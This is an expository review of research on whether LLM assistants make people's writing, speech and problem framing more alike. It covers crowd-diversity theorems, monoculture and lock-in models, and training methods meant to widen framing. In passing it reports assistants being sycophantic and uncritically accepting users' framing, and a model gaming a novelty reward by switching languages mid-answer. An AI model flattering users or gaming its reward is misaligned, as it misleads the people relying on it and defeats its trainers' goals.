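Evans compares the narrowing to what happened when academic journals went online. The comparison is useful because online journals make some work easier to find and build on, even though they don't suggest topics or argue for them. Assistants could narrow problem definitions in the same way, without reframing anything. Someone who finds that ChatGPT is better at drafting difficult messages than at judging whether a friendship is worth saving might gradually treat more of their troubles as messages to draft.

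The comparison between scientists isn't randomized either. Ambitious researchers with large teams may adopt new methods earlier and publish more anyway, so part of the gain in output may not be due to AI. It's harder to explain the narrower range of topics that way, but researchers drawn to popular fields may also adopt AI earlier.

刘 describes a more recent study of over 400,000 articles in Web of Science, a database of scientific publications. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more articles each, and the articles became more similar in content and style. The similarity in content matters more here, since LLM editing alone could explain the similarity in style.

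Greater similarity between papers doesn't necessarily mean that scientists define their problems more alike. More of them now study AI itself, and a boom in any subject makes papers more similar. Rising output could also contribute. A scientist's own papers usually resemble one another, so if the researchers compared each article with the ones most similar to it, similarity would rise when everyone wrote more, even if research programmes stayed as different as before.

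*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) proposes a more worrying link between the two trends. LLMs may make "familiar research frames easier to use", so researchers could produce more papers that resemble existing work. A researcher on a deadline might accept the first framing an assistant drafts for the introduction, which would probably be a common one. To test this, researchers could sort papers on one topic by how they define the problem, then calculate the effective number of definitions for each year.

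### Words that move into speech

Speech seems harder to hand over to a machine than writing, so changes in how people speak could show that LLMs affect people and not just their documents. Abdulhai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, which found that people had begun to use LLM-like language when speaking. In recordings of talks, words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common after its release.

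Speakers may read from notes that ChatGPT drafted, so even in talks, part of the change may be machine-written text read aloud. Unscripted conversations would be better evidence. Speakers can also pick up a word from colleagues or articles without using an assistant. That would be a real change in human language, and it would spread the influence to people who never use a chatbot.

刘 reports that a growing number of people avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, because they don't want others to think a machine wrote their text. 刘 also quotes a sceptic, the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who argues that new small-scale cultures keep appearing even as some broad measures, such as the number of languages, decline. However, avoiding AI-sounding words would do little to preserve the different ways people define problems, since a writer can remove every such word and still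 keep the assistant's account of what the problem is.

The spread of "delve" is weak evidence that people are thinking alike, because the word doesn't imply any particular view of a problem. Words such as "boundaries", "toxic" and "burnout" would be more informative, because each includes a judgment about what is wrong. Researchers could count how often people apply these words to different kinds of trouble in recordings of ordinary conversation. They would need a long record from before 2022, since therapy vocabulary was already spreading through podcasts and social media when ChatGPT appeared.

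## What a group loses when its members think alike

If people are starting to write alike, and perhaps to think alike, this is a loss only if groups gain something from variety. Sourati and colleagues argue that they do. Their opinion paper, which *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in 2026, comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

- groups do better when their members think in different ways;
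- when many people share the same LLMs, their thinking becomes less varied;
- so groups will do worse.

Experiments such as Conlon and Schwardmann's can show that a chatbot makes people's decisions more alike, but they rarely measure whether the group ends up worse off. Sourati and colleagues assume, without saying so, that a group loses more from reduced variety than its members gain from the assistant's help.

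They rely mainly on earlier work for the claim that variety helps. They quote John Stuart Mill, who wrote that people come to know a subject only by hearing from "persons of every variety of opinion". They appeal to the wisdom of crowds, in which the errors in many people's guesses cancel out. They also write that groups whose members reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals, citing only a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page.

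### The crowd and its members

Page gave the wisdom of crowds an exact form, the diversity prediction theorem. Several people guess a number, and the crowd's guess is the mean of theirs. Then:

crowd's squared error = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses

The variance is the average squared distance between a member's guess and the crowd's mean. In the proof of the theorem, t is the truth, c is the crowd's mean and g is one member's guess.

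1. Split the member's error into two parts: g − t = (g − c) + (c − t).
2. Square both sides: (g − t)² = (g − c)² + 2(g − c)(c − t) + (c − t)².
3. Average over all the members. The middle term disappears, because the distances above the mean exactly balance those below it. The members' average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the crowd's squared error, and moving the variance to the other side gives the theorem.

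Suppose three people independently guess how many guests will come to a wedding. They guess 70, 100 and 130, and 110 come. The table compares these guesses with three ways an assistant might bring them closer together.

| | Guesses | Members' average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70, 100, 130 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| Assistant suggests about 91 | 90, 92, 94 | 327 | 3 | 324 |
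| Assistant suggests 100 | 98, 100, 102 | 103 | 3 | 100 |
| Assistant suggests about 109 | 106, 108, 110 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

In the second row, the members' average squared error falls by more than half, and two of the three people make better guesses than before. But the group's mean guess is now off by 18 guests instead of 10. On their own, one person guessed too high and the others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out. With the assistant, all three guess too low, so their errors no longer cancel out.

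The variance is the same in the last three rows, but the crowd does worse in one, equally well in another and much better in the last. Losing variety therefore doesn't by itself make the crowd less accurate. If everyone copies an assistant whose answer is more accurate than a typical member's guess but less accurate than the crowd's mean, individuals become more accurate and the crowd becomes less accurate. That could easily happen in large groups. If people's guesses are typically off by 30 and their errors are independent, the mean of 100 guesses is typically off by about 3. If everyone instead copies an assistant that is off by 18, the mean is off by 18 however many people are in the group.

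Errors in real crowds are often not independent. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, students had five seconds to estimate a product, and most guessed far too low. Averaging their guesses could not have corrected this, but an assistant that did the multiplication would have improved both the individual answers and the average.

### Teams of varied problem solvers

The theorem is about pooling guesses, whereas Hong and Page's 2004 paper is about searching for solutions. They simulated a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value up to 100. Each simulated problem solver had one of the 1,320 possible ordered lists of three different step lengths from 1 to 12. A solver with the list 3, 7, 12 checked the position three places ahead, then seven, then twelve, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to an improvement.

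Hong and Page ranked the solvers by the average value they reached, then compared a team of the best ten with a team of ten chosen at random. Whenever one member of a team got stuck, another took over. The random team finished about two points higher. The best solvers tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck in similar places and could do little to help one another.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that supports the same conclusion. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, and that whenever one gets stuck on a worse one, another can improve on it. If the pool of solvers is large enough, a team chosen at random will then almost certainly beat a team of the pool's best individuals.

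The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in 2014. She found a gap in the proof, which an extra condition can close, but argued that the repaired theorem has little content. In a big enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the single best solver, so the theorem compares those copies with a team that by assumption can always find a way forward. She also argued that the simulation illustrates a fact programmers already knew, that adding randomness can improve a search, rather than a fact about human diversity.

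Patrick Grim and colleagues later changed the simulation so that neighbouring positions had related values. Skill on one problem then carried over to others, as expertise usually does in real life, and teams of the best solvers could beat random ones. Sourati and colleagues' word "consistently" is therefore too strong, since whether variety beats ability depends on the kind of problem.

One assumption that Thompson criticised, that a group can consist of copies of its best member, is more realistic for assistants than for people. If ten colleagues ask the same assistant the same question and bring its answers to a meeting, the result may be close to having ten copies of one very able adviser in the room. It is harder to know whether the colleagues would have got any further without the assistant.

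Hong and Page's theory also fits problem frames better than the theorem about guesses does, because its solvers can represent the problem in different ways. But the solvers all agree on how good each solution is, so the theory doesn't cover people who disagree about the goal. With the slow elevator, someone who thinks the problem is speed would see no value in the mirrors, while someone who thinks the problem is boredom would rate them highly.

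### Variety for long enough

In research, variety may matter most before a question is settled. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who choose between two methods without knowing which works better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better and shares the results with some or all of the others. Communities where everyone shared results with everyone else learned faster but were more likely to settle on the worse method. An unlucky run of early results could lead everyone to abandon the better method, and nobody would then produce the evidence to correct the mistake.

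Suppose, as a simplified example, that an old treatment works for 50 per cent of patients and a new one for 60 per cent. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment will work for four or fewer about one time in six. If five teams all judge it by the same trial, there is about a one-in-six chance that they all give up the new treatment. If each team runs its own ten-patient trial, the chance that all five get such a poor result is about one in 8,000.

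Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. A large study in the 1950s failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and for decades few researchers pursued the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers.

Variety helps in this model only if it eventually ends. When Zollman made scientists both stubborn and poorly connected, they disagreed for too long and did badly. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that restricting communication helps only when the question is hard, such as when the two methods are almost equally good and there are few scientists to test them.

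An assistant that gives every researcher the same summary of a field works like the community in which everyone hears everything at once. If it describes an idea as discredited, many people may drop it at the same time. The model also suggests that an assistant would do more harm by bringing people's views together before they have tested their own ideas than afterwards.

### Two employers and one algorithm

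*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) shows that several employers can make worse hires by all using the same algorithm, even if it judges candidates better than any of them and doesn't fail unexpectedly.

Here is an invented example with the same logic. Two firms each hire one person from a large pool that contains a single outstanding candidate. A firm's own interviewers recognise this candidate 50 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 70 per cent of the time. Interviewers at different firms make independent mistakes. The firms choose in random order, and a firm that fails to recognise the candidate ranks them too low to hire.

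If both firms use their own interviewers, the chance that at least one firm recognises the candidate is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent. Each firm hires the candidate half of that time. If both use the algorithm, they have the same ranking, so the chance is only 70 per cent. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the candidate in each case.

| | Other firm uses interviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
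|---|---|---|
| This firm uses interviewers | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 35 per cent chance of hiring the candidate, instead of the 37.5 per cent it would have had if neither had adopted it. The firms would do best as a pair if only one adopted it. The algorithm and the interviewers would then make different mistakes, and one of the firms would hire the candidate 85 per cent of the time. An assistant may therefore help a group while only some of its members use it and harm the group once everyone does.

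The loss in this example is small, and it would disappear if the interviewers at both firms shared the same prejudices. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, but leaves the question open for other models.

Something similar could happen with problem frames when people want the same scarce thing. If assistants told many unhappy employees that they were in the wrong career and recommended the same retraining, those people would end up competing for the same jobs. Telling a thousand people to talk honestly with a sister would not cause this problem, because one person's conversation would not make anyone else's less useful.

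### Beliefs that go round in a circle

So far the assistant's answer has been fixed, but companies also train assistants on what users write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models what this could do to people's beliefs. Lock-in here means that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant, while the alternatives disappear.

In the model, one assistant and many users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and reports a belief to the assistant, which combines the reported beliefs and sends back the result. Users then combine this result with their own measurements as if it came from an independent source, although it already contains their own beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The assistant learns from their inflated confidence, and the process repeats.

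Whether the beliefs lock in depends on the product of the number of users, the weight the assistant gives each user's stated confidence, and the weight each user gives the assistant's. If the product is below 1, confidence shrinks each time it passes from the users to the assistant and back, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows with each pass. At 1.1, an early mistake has more than twice its original weight after eight passes, and new measurements can't outweigh it. With 100 users, weights of just over a tenth are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

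How alarming this is for assistants with hundreds of millions of users depends on how the assistant combines their beliefs. If it averaged them instead of adding up their confidence, the weight on each user would shrink as the number of users grew. With 100 users, each would get a weight of one hundredth, and the product would equal the weight users give the assistant. Lock-in would then require users to trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each individual less as a group gets larger.

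The result also shows that beliefs settle away from the truth, but not how far away. Where many users' first measurements were averaged, the error could be small. In the model, users never talk to one another and the assistant gets information only from them, although conversation between users and outside information would help to correct mistakes. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking and the LLM's own abilities could prevent lock-in.

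They also simulated 100 people who held views on four contentious topics, such as population decline, and repeatedly consulted an authority that had read everyone's views. The group ended up close to one extreme on every topic. But the same small LLM, GPT-4.1 Nano, simulated both the authority and all 100 people, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's tendencies.

Their evidence from real users is more relevant because it concerns what people themselves bring up. They analysed 837,989 conversations from a site that gave 167,062 people access to OpenAI's models over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree, from general to specific, and measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. For concepts about morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned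 downward at each of the three version updates they could test.

Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users. All six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. A new version of the model answers differently, which could change what people write even if the model had learned nothing from users. The updates therefore provide only weak evidence of a feedback loop between users and the model, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

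### Losing knowledge without becoming alike

A group can also lose from using AI even when its members get different advice. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, modelled decisions that need two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of diseases and specific knowledge of the patient. Working hard on a case teaches the doctor about that patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. When an AI agent supplies the specific knowledge, this work becomes less worthwhile, so people do less of it and add less to general knowledge, which becomes outdated as the world changes. With less general knowledge to build on, effort becomes even less worthwhile.

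The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent fall in the reward for extra effort makes people cut their effort by about a third. Below 4, better AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't create a trap. Above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses what it has, and once the AI is accurate enough, every community loses its general knowledge.

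When general knowledge is scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. The figure of 4 is the elasticity at which the effort people choose to make falls by the same amount. At 6, their effort falls to about an eighth, which is no longer enough, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people's welfare first rises and then falls as the AI becomes more accurate. The researchers therefore consider making AI advice deliberately less precise. They also find that better ways of pooling human knowledge always help.

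Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity in question. They cite a study that found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, but programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats, or putting the time they save into harder problems. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real communities have older members who can pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results about collapse.

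The model also assumes that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge and, in its main version, that AI adds nothing to the general stock. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some general knowledge, the stock no longer fell to zero, but the other conclusions were similar.

The model's AI gives each person advice about their own circumstances, so nothing in the model makes people more alike, though it is sometimes grouped with warnings about homogenization. It is a reason to worry about what groups lose by relying on assistants, but not evidence that variety helps them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several local systems, each trained on the beliefs of people nearby or on one topic, with a single global system. Replacing the local systems with the global one makes people's learning worse about at least one aspect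 of the world. This is closer to what happens when people who used to ask different friends, colleagues and professionals all ask the same assistant.

### Is the lost variety worth keeping?

One objection to the premise that groups do better when their members think differently is that some variety is simply error. If a fourth person joins the wedding party and guesses 400, the variance rises from 600 to 17,325, and the crowd's squared error rises from 100 to 4,225. A group benefits from members who are reasonably accurate and make different mistakes. That narrower premise is more plausible but harder to apply, because the effective number of frames doesn't distinguish useful views from mistaken ones.

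A related objection is that shared frames help people work together. If four people run a weekly meeting that goes badly, and one blames a rude colleague, another the lack of a speaking order, a third the long agenda and a fourth the room, they will struggle to fix anything until they agree on what to fix. Sourati and colleagues accept that variety makes communication and coordination harder, and cite research in which researchers with moderately diverse knowledge had more impact on society than those with much less or much more diverse knowledge. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) adds that standardized knowledge is easier to translate from one field to another.

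The objection is strong for teams but much weaker for whole populations. The four people need to agree with one another, but not with people running meetings in other offices. Millions of strangers gain little coordination from taking the same view of their separate meetings. If one office's solution works badly, the others will also have fewer alternatives to copy.

The most important objection to applying the diversity prediction theorem to problem frames is that the theorem is about estimates. When someone decides whether to see a job offer as a career decision or as a decision about a relationship, there is no true value for a crowd to approach, and nobody averages the answers. Variety may still help, but this objection removes one of the main reasons for thinking so in the case of goals.

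A group can lose while each member gains only if the members' results are connected. If 100 people each have trouble with a different colleague, the group's result is just the sum of theirs, so an assistant that helps most of them and harms nobody helps the group. The wedding guests' results are connected because someone combines their guesses. People may also vote or decide together, as in a committee, compete for the same thing, like the two employers, or learn from one another, like Zollman's scientists.

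Someone who complains to a friend about a colleague may hear a view they had not considered, but the conversation is less useful if both have already absorbed the same view from the same assistant. *A Theory of Information, Variation* describes the range of perspectives and "problem formulations" in a community as a kind of capital that helps the community deal with shocks and new problems. By this argument, variety is useful even if most of the frames are never needed, but nobody has measured how useful it is for everyday problems. People may also value a world with many ideas of how to live for its own sake, which requires a moral argument rather than a theorem about the accuracy of crowds.

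### Do people want to be different?

The remaining objection is that shared LLMs don't make people's thinking less varied, at least in the long run. It rests partly on Alberto Acerbi's point that new small-scale cultures keep appearing, which 刘 attributes to people's wish to be unique.

Competition could have a similar effect. In the model in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), people who use the same AI tool tend to receive similar material, but competition reduces this similarity in markets that reward novelty. Some evidence for this comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of code from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests. After ChatGPT's release, contestants quickly converged on 42 as the seed, an arbitrary number that fixes a program's random choices. But their strategies did not necessarily become more alike. Contestants who copy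 a rival's strategy give up their chance to do better, while copying a seed has no such disadvantage.

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, describe a possibility they call "cultural collapse", in which reliance on AI-generated content reduces variation and innovation until culture develops more slowly. Their model compares people who use AI to complement their own work with people who use it as a substitute, so even on this pessimistic view, much depends on how people use AI.

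Past fears about new technologies are a reason for caution about this one. Plato's *Phaedrus* contains the worry that writing would weaken memory, and Kallel and El Louadi cite the long record of similar fears as one objection to the model of knowledge collapse. Sourati and colleagues reply that LLMs are different. Schools and books could also make people more alike, but students and readers had to absorb what they were taught and adapt it to their own use, which made it partly theirs. An LLM can do the reasoning and the wording for them. This reply is convincing for an essay that someone has an LLM write entirely, but less so for advice about a colleague, because the person still has to decide whether the advice fits and act on it.

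The wish to be distinct probably does less to preserve variety in how people define their problems than it does in art or writing. A novelist can see that many books have similar plots and has a reason to write something else. Someone whose assistant suggests that a quarrel with a sister is about boundaries can't see how many other people define their quarrels that way, and loses no readers or customers by accepting the suggestion. The new small-scale cultures may not help much either, since two groups can differ in their music, slang and clothes while their members all describe their troubles at work as burnout.

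## Assistants designed to protect or widen the user's framing

Assistants could make problem definitions more alike because they give everyone similar suggestions, because people adopt those suggestions too readily, or both. An experiment that changes only one of these can show whether it matters. Researchers have tried several such changes, some with people and some only with models. Most of these studies were aimed at improving stories, campaigns or designs, so they rarely measured problem frames.

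### Giving different people different suggestions

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, everyone who wrote on a given topic received ideas that GPT-4 had generated from the same request. Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman tested whether this had made the stories alike in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*. They used an LLM to write profiles of ten imaginary authors with different cultural backgrounds, interests and thinking styles, then had GPT-4o produce 30 plots in the voice of each. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, plots by the same persona averaged 87.4 and plots by different personas averaged 82.9. Thirty plots generated from Doshi and Hauser's request, without a persona, averaged 91.0.

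The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a technology enthusiast from the Caribbean who liked comedy. The least distinctive was Elena, a North American with an entrepreneurial outlook, perhaps because her profile was close to what LLMs write by default. The personas may not be the only reason the plots were more varied, however, because GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots as one list, which makes repetition easier to avoid, while GPT-4 answered the plain request 30 separate times.

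Wan and Kalman then had 97 people in the UK write stories, either alone or with the option of one plot or up to five plots drawn at random from the 300. Stories were less similar than those of people who wrote alone, by 0.49 points with one plot and 0.36 with up to five, though both differences could be due to chance. Doshi and Hauser found increases in similarity of 0.87 and 0.72. Wan and Kalman's sample was small, but their margin of error makes increases that large unlikely. They had no group using plots from the plain request, so the comparison is between two studies with different participants. It is still the best evidence from human participants that AI ideas make people's work alike mainly when everyone gets similar ideas.

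Dong and Yakura found that giving LLMs personas did not make their metaphors as varied as people's. They built a persona for each of their 644 human writers, using details such as age, first language, education and politics, and had three LLMs write metaphors in the writers' place. Every simulated set was less varied than every human set, including the one from people who had received AI suggestions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75 per cent of the variety of people working alone. Making the models choose words more randomly increased variety up to a point, but at the most random setting about one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words was gibberish.

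### Fitting the assistant to the person

Personalization should also make an assistant's help vary in ways that reflect differences between users. *CreativityBot* (Kelley and Riedl, 2025) analysed marketing campaigns that 173 Americans with relevant work experience wrote for an invented company selling lab-grown meat. About half used GPT-4o with general instructions to build on their ideas. The rest used a version that also had a summary of their personality, reasoning and creativity, and of an interview about how they worked.

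The personalized assistant led to better campaigns, especially among people with fewer marketing skills. To measure variety, Kelley and Riedl had GPT-4o extract each campaign's themes and counted a theme as unique if no other theme in the same group was very similar. The two groups did not differ significantly overall. The personalized group had more campaigns in the most creative tenth, 12.8 per cent against 5.7, but that is 11 people against five, which could easily be chance.

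One reason may be that everyone received the same initial campaign idea. Another may be the information the assistant had about each person. The agents in Matz and colleagues' second study had some information about people's tastes, and they chose more distinctive films and books than people chose for themselves. Tastes are a reason to recommend a different film, but conscientiousness or skill at puzzles gives an assistant little reason to frame lab-grown meat differently. An assistant with information about a person's circumstances and commitments might vary its problem frames more, but neither study tested that.

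### Training a model to vary its answers

Developers can also train the model itself to vary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called DARLING, which works in four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same request.
2. A classifier sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing.
3. Each answer gets a diversity score, the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.
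4. The training program multiplies this score by a quality score from a reward model, and makes the model more likely to produce answers with a high result.

Suppose six of eight answers about an interrupting colleague recommend a private talk, one suggests a speaking order, and one suggests giving the colleague another chance to be heard. Each of the six differs from two of the other seven, so with a quality score of 0.9 it gets a reward of 0.9 × 2/7, or about 0.26. The two unusual answers differ from all the others, so with a quality score of only 0.7 they each get a reward of 0.7. Multiplying quality by difference also keeps the reward for a unique but useless answer close to zero.

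Li and colleagues trained two Llama models with DARLING and compared them with the same models trained on quality alone. The table shows the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which tests how varied a model's answers are, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares answers for quality.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | None added | 5.28 | 31.9 |
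| | Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7 |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | None added | 2.95 | 44.6 |
| | Quality only | 2.31 | 73.3 |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4 |

Jiang and colleagues suspected that training on predicted ratings narrows a model's answers, but did not train a model to test this. These results show that it can, and that the narrowing isn't necessary for quality. When a user asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, the larger model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

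The kind of variety developers reward also matters. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of distinct meanings, the smaller model gave only 3.59 distinct answers. On mathematics problems, a model trained this way often earned the reward by switching languages or adding comments about how hard the problem was.

These results come from tests on models, and nobody has measured whether people who consult a model trained with DARLING end up with more varied views. The classifier also sorts answers by meaning, which is finer than sorting them by frame. "Talk to your colleague privately" and "write your colleague a note" would probably count as different answers, although both treat the colleague's behaviour as the problem. A version for advice would need a classifier that recognises problem frames.

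### Asking people to go first

Another option is to keep the suggestions the same but change when people see them. In Dong and Yakura's experiment with people, metaphors stayed varied when writers invented their own before an AI helped to explain them, and became more alike when the AI supplied metaphors at the start. The writers who went first differed from the others in two ways: they had committed to a metaphor, and they never saw a rival one from the AI. The result is often taken as a case for thinking first and asking later, but it doesn't show which difference mattered. Testing that would require letting people commit and then showing them alternatives. Dong and Yakura cite work by Qin and colleagues that comes closer, in which introducing an LLM after people had thought of ideas preserved more original ideas than starting with it.

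People may not choose to come up with their own ideas before turning to the AI, because doing so raises their ratings less. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI-supplied metaphors raised native English speakers' ratings for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points, compared with 2.9 when the AI only helped with explanations. Non-native speakers overall showed no clear gain from help with explanations. Those who worked with the AI in their own language did end up with higher ratings and more variety than people working without AI, but only 84 people across both AI conditions chose their own language. The gains from AI-supplied ideas were largest among the weaker metaphors, so the most creative writers would have lost little by coming up with their own ideas first.

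Someone who writes down "my colleague is rude" before opening a chat will probably find it easier to notice when the assistant redefines the problem. Writing it down could also make a narrow framing harder to change, so this step protects the variety people already have without adding any.

### Questions, options and branches

An assistant that asks questions lets the user supply the content. Xu, Konnova and colleagues (2025), in *Productive vs. Reflective*, gave 47 students a general problem, such as difficulty keeping up with coursework, and had them work through the "5 Whys". One group worked without AI. In the second, GPT-4 read each answer and asked the next "why". In the third, GPT-4 filled in every question and answer in advance. Everyone then rewrote the problem in their own words.

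Students who answered the AI's questions covered about 1.4 more topics in their new problem statements than students without AI, and students who received the completed exercise covered about 1.5 more. Those who answered questions also considered their first solutions more creative than the other AI group considered theirs. One student who received the completed exercise said, "I don't think I did much independent thinking". On this evidence, questions broaden a person's view about as much as ready-made answers do, and leave more of the thinking to the person.

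But Xu and colleagues counted topics within each student's statement. If GPT-4's questions led all 16 students in a group to add sleep, workload and phones, every statement would be broader, but the group could have fewer problem frames than before. Researchers could check this by comparing the existing statements across students.

Questions also fail when people can't answer them. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that built COTRACE) trained small models to help people who don't yet know what they want. An LLM plays a user whose wishes form a tree from general to specific. The user might know only that a story should include an animal, with "a pet" and then "a cat" further down the tree. The user can't ask for a cat until the model has brought it up. The model earns a point for each wish it uncovers and loses up to one point for long replies.

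With simulated users, training raised the score for uncovering wishes in creative writing to 45.2, from the 39.0 that the Qwen model achieved with the best instructions alone. Instructions made the Llama model slightly worse, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer. Offering concrete options worked better. The trained model also did slightly better than the ordinary one with 75 real people who wrote a story, poem or essay. Among its users, 84 per cent rated the interaction at least eight out of ten, compared with 80 per cent for the ordinary model and 72 per cent for the one with instructions. These percentages fit groups of 25, in which the gap between 84 and 80 is one person.

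The simulation can't show whether such a model would make people more alike, because every simulated user starts with fixed wishes that the model can only uncover. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real people may form their wishes during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want. Some participants called the options "a bit standardised", and the researchers found that even when their models offered several options, these were often too similar to help. This similarity matters more for a model that talks through possibilities, since COTRACE traced more of users' requirements to talkative chat systems than to agents.

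People also have to use the options they are given. In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) built an interface that lets users branch a conversation and follow several lines of thought side by side. Twenty-four people used it for their own work over five days. Branching helped some of them explore alternatives, but adoption was uneven and most of the work stayed in the ordinary chat.

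### A tool built on Dorst's method

Shin and colleagues found no benefit from leading designers through Dorst's nine steps with GPT-4o. Sood, Wan and colleagues, in *What makes LLM-generated Answers Valuable for Research Problem Reframing?*, presented at the International Conference on Computational Creativity (ICCC) in 2026, tried a shorter version with more personal context. Seven research students spent over an hour writing notes on papers they had read, then posed three open questions from their own research. An LLM answered each question nine times, three times with each of these methods:

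- from the question and the student's research interest alone;
- with the student's notes and papers added;
- with the notes and papers, and four of Dorst's steps in sequence: the problem's history, what makes it hard, the people involved, and new frames.

Each student picked the nine most interesting of 27 answers without being told which method had produced them. Of the 63 picks, 29 came from Dorst's steps and 17 from each of the other two methods. Of the 21 top-three picks, 11 came from Dorst's steps, seven from the question alone, and three from the notes without the steps. So personal context did not help by itself, and the order in which the model worked through it seemed to matter.

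Some of the students' favourite answers clarified ideas they already had. Others introduced something they had not considered, and only these resemble reframing. Five of the seven students said their top answers made them rethink their questions to some extent, but another found nothing surprising or inspiring in the answers. Nobody checked whether the students later changed their questions, and no group worked without AI. Each student also had different questions, so the experiment can't show whether the tool leads people with the same problem to the same frame.

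### More challenges, or more varied ones

Some of these designs make an assistant more likely to move people away from their first frame, while personas and DARLING make its suggestions more varied. These two changes can work against each other, as the earlier example of the interrupting colleague shows. The 100 people start with five frames and an effective number of 4.4. The table assumes that the assistant persuades everyone it challenges, and it uses three rates of challenge: roughly the rate for LLMs in ELEPHANT, the rate for human advisers, and the rate for GPT-4o when Cheng and colleagues told it to challenge people if appropriate.

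| People challenged | All move to the most popular frame | They spread evenly over the five frames |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 98 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

If an assistant challenges users' framings only as often as LLMs typically do, whether its challenges are alike has little effect on the variety of ways people define their problems. The effect is large if it challenges them as often as humans do. An assistant that challenges nearly everybody either wipes out that variety or maximises it, depending on whether its challenges are alike. The real differences would be smaller, because real users would resist more often and many challenges from models are shallow. Still, a company that trains its assistant to question users more, without checking whether it steers them all the same way, could reduce variety more than one whose assistant agrees with everybody.

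The most useful assistant would probably base its challenges to a user's framing on the details they give, which would keep frames as varied as people's situations. Spreading people evenly across frames is not a good aim in itself, since a frame that fits one person's problem may be wrong for another's.

### What the companies say they want

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to look for the aim behind a request without reading too much into it, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Anthropic recognises that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the differences between people.

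OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's models should help users make their own decisions, avoid steering them, and question assumptions where appropriate. Most of the guidelines are defaults that users and developers can override. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the social good, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

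Anthropic and OpenAI both want their assistants to serve users' real aims without pushing an agenda. Anthropic directly addresses the risk of users coming to think alike, while OpenAI relies mainly on objectivity and user control. User control protects variety only if users ask for different things, and an objective assistant can still frame a problem the same way for everyone.

These are statements of intent, and the measurements described earlier show that the assistants often fell short of them. Claude was still often sycophantic about relationships after Anthropic published the constitution, though its newer models did better, and ChatGPT usually accepted users' framing. Neither company seems to have published data on how much its assistant's framing varies across users with similar problems.
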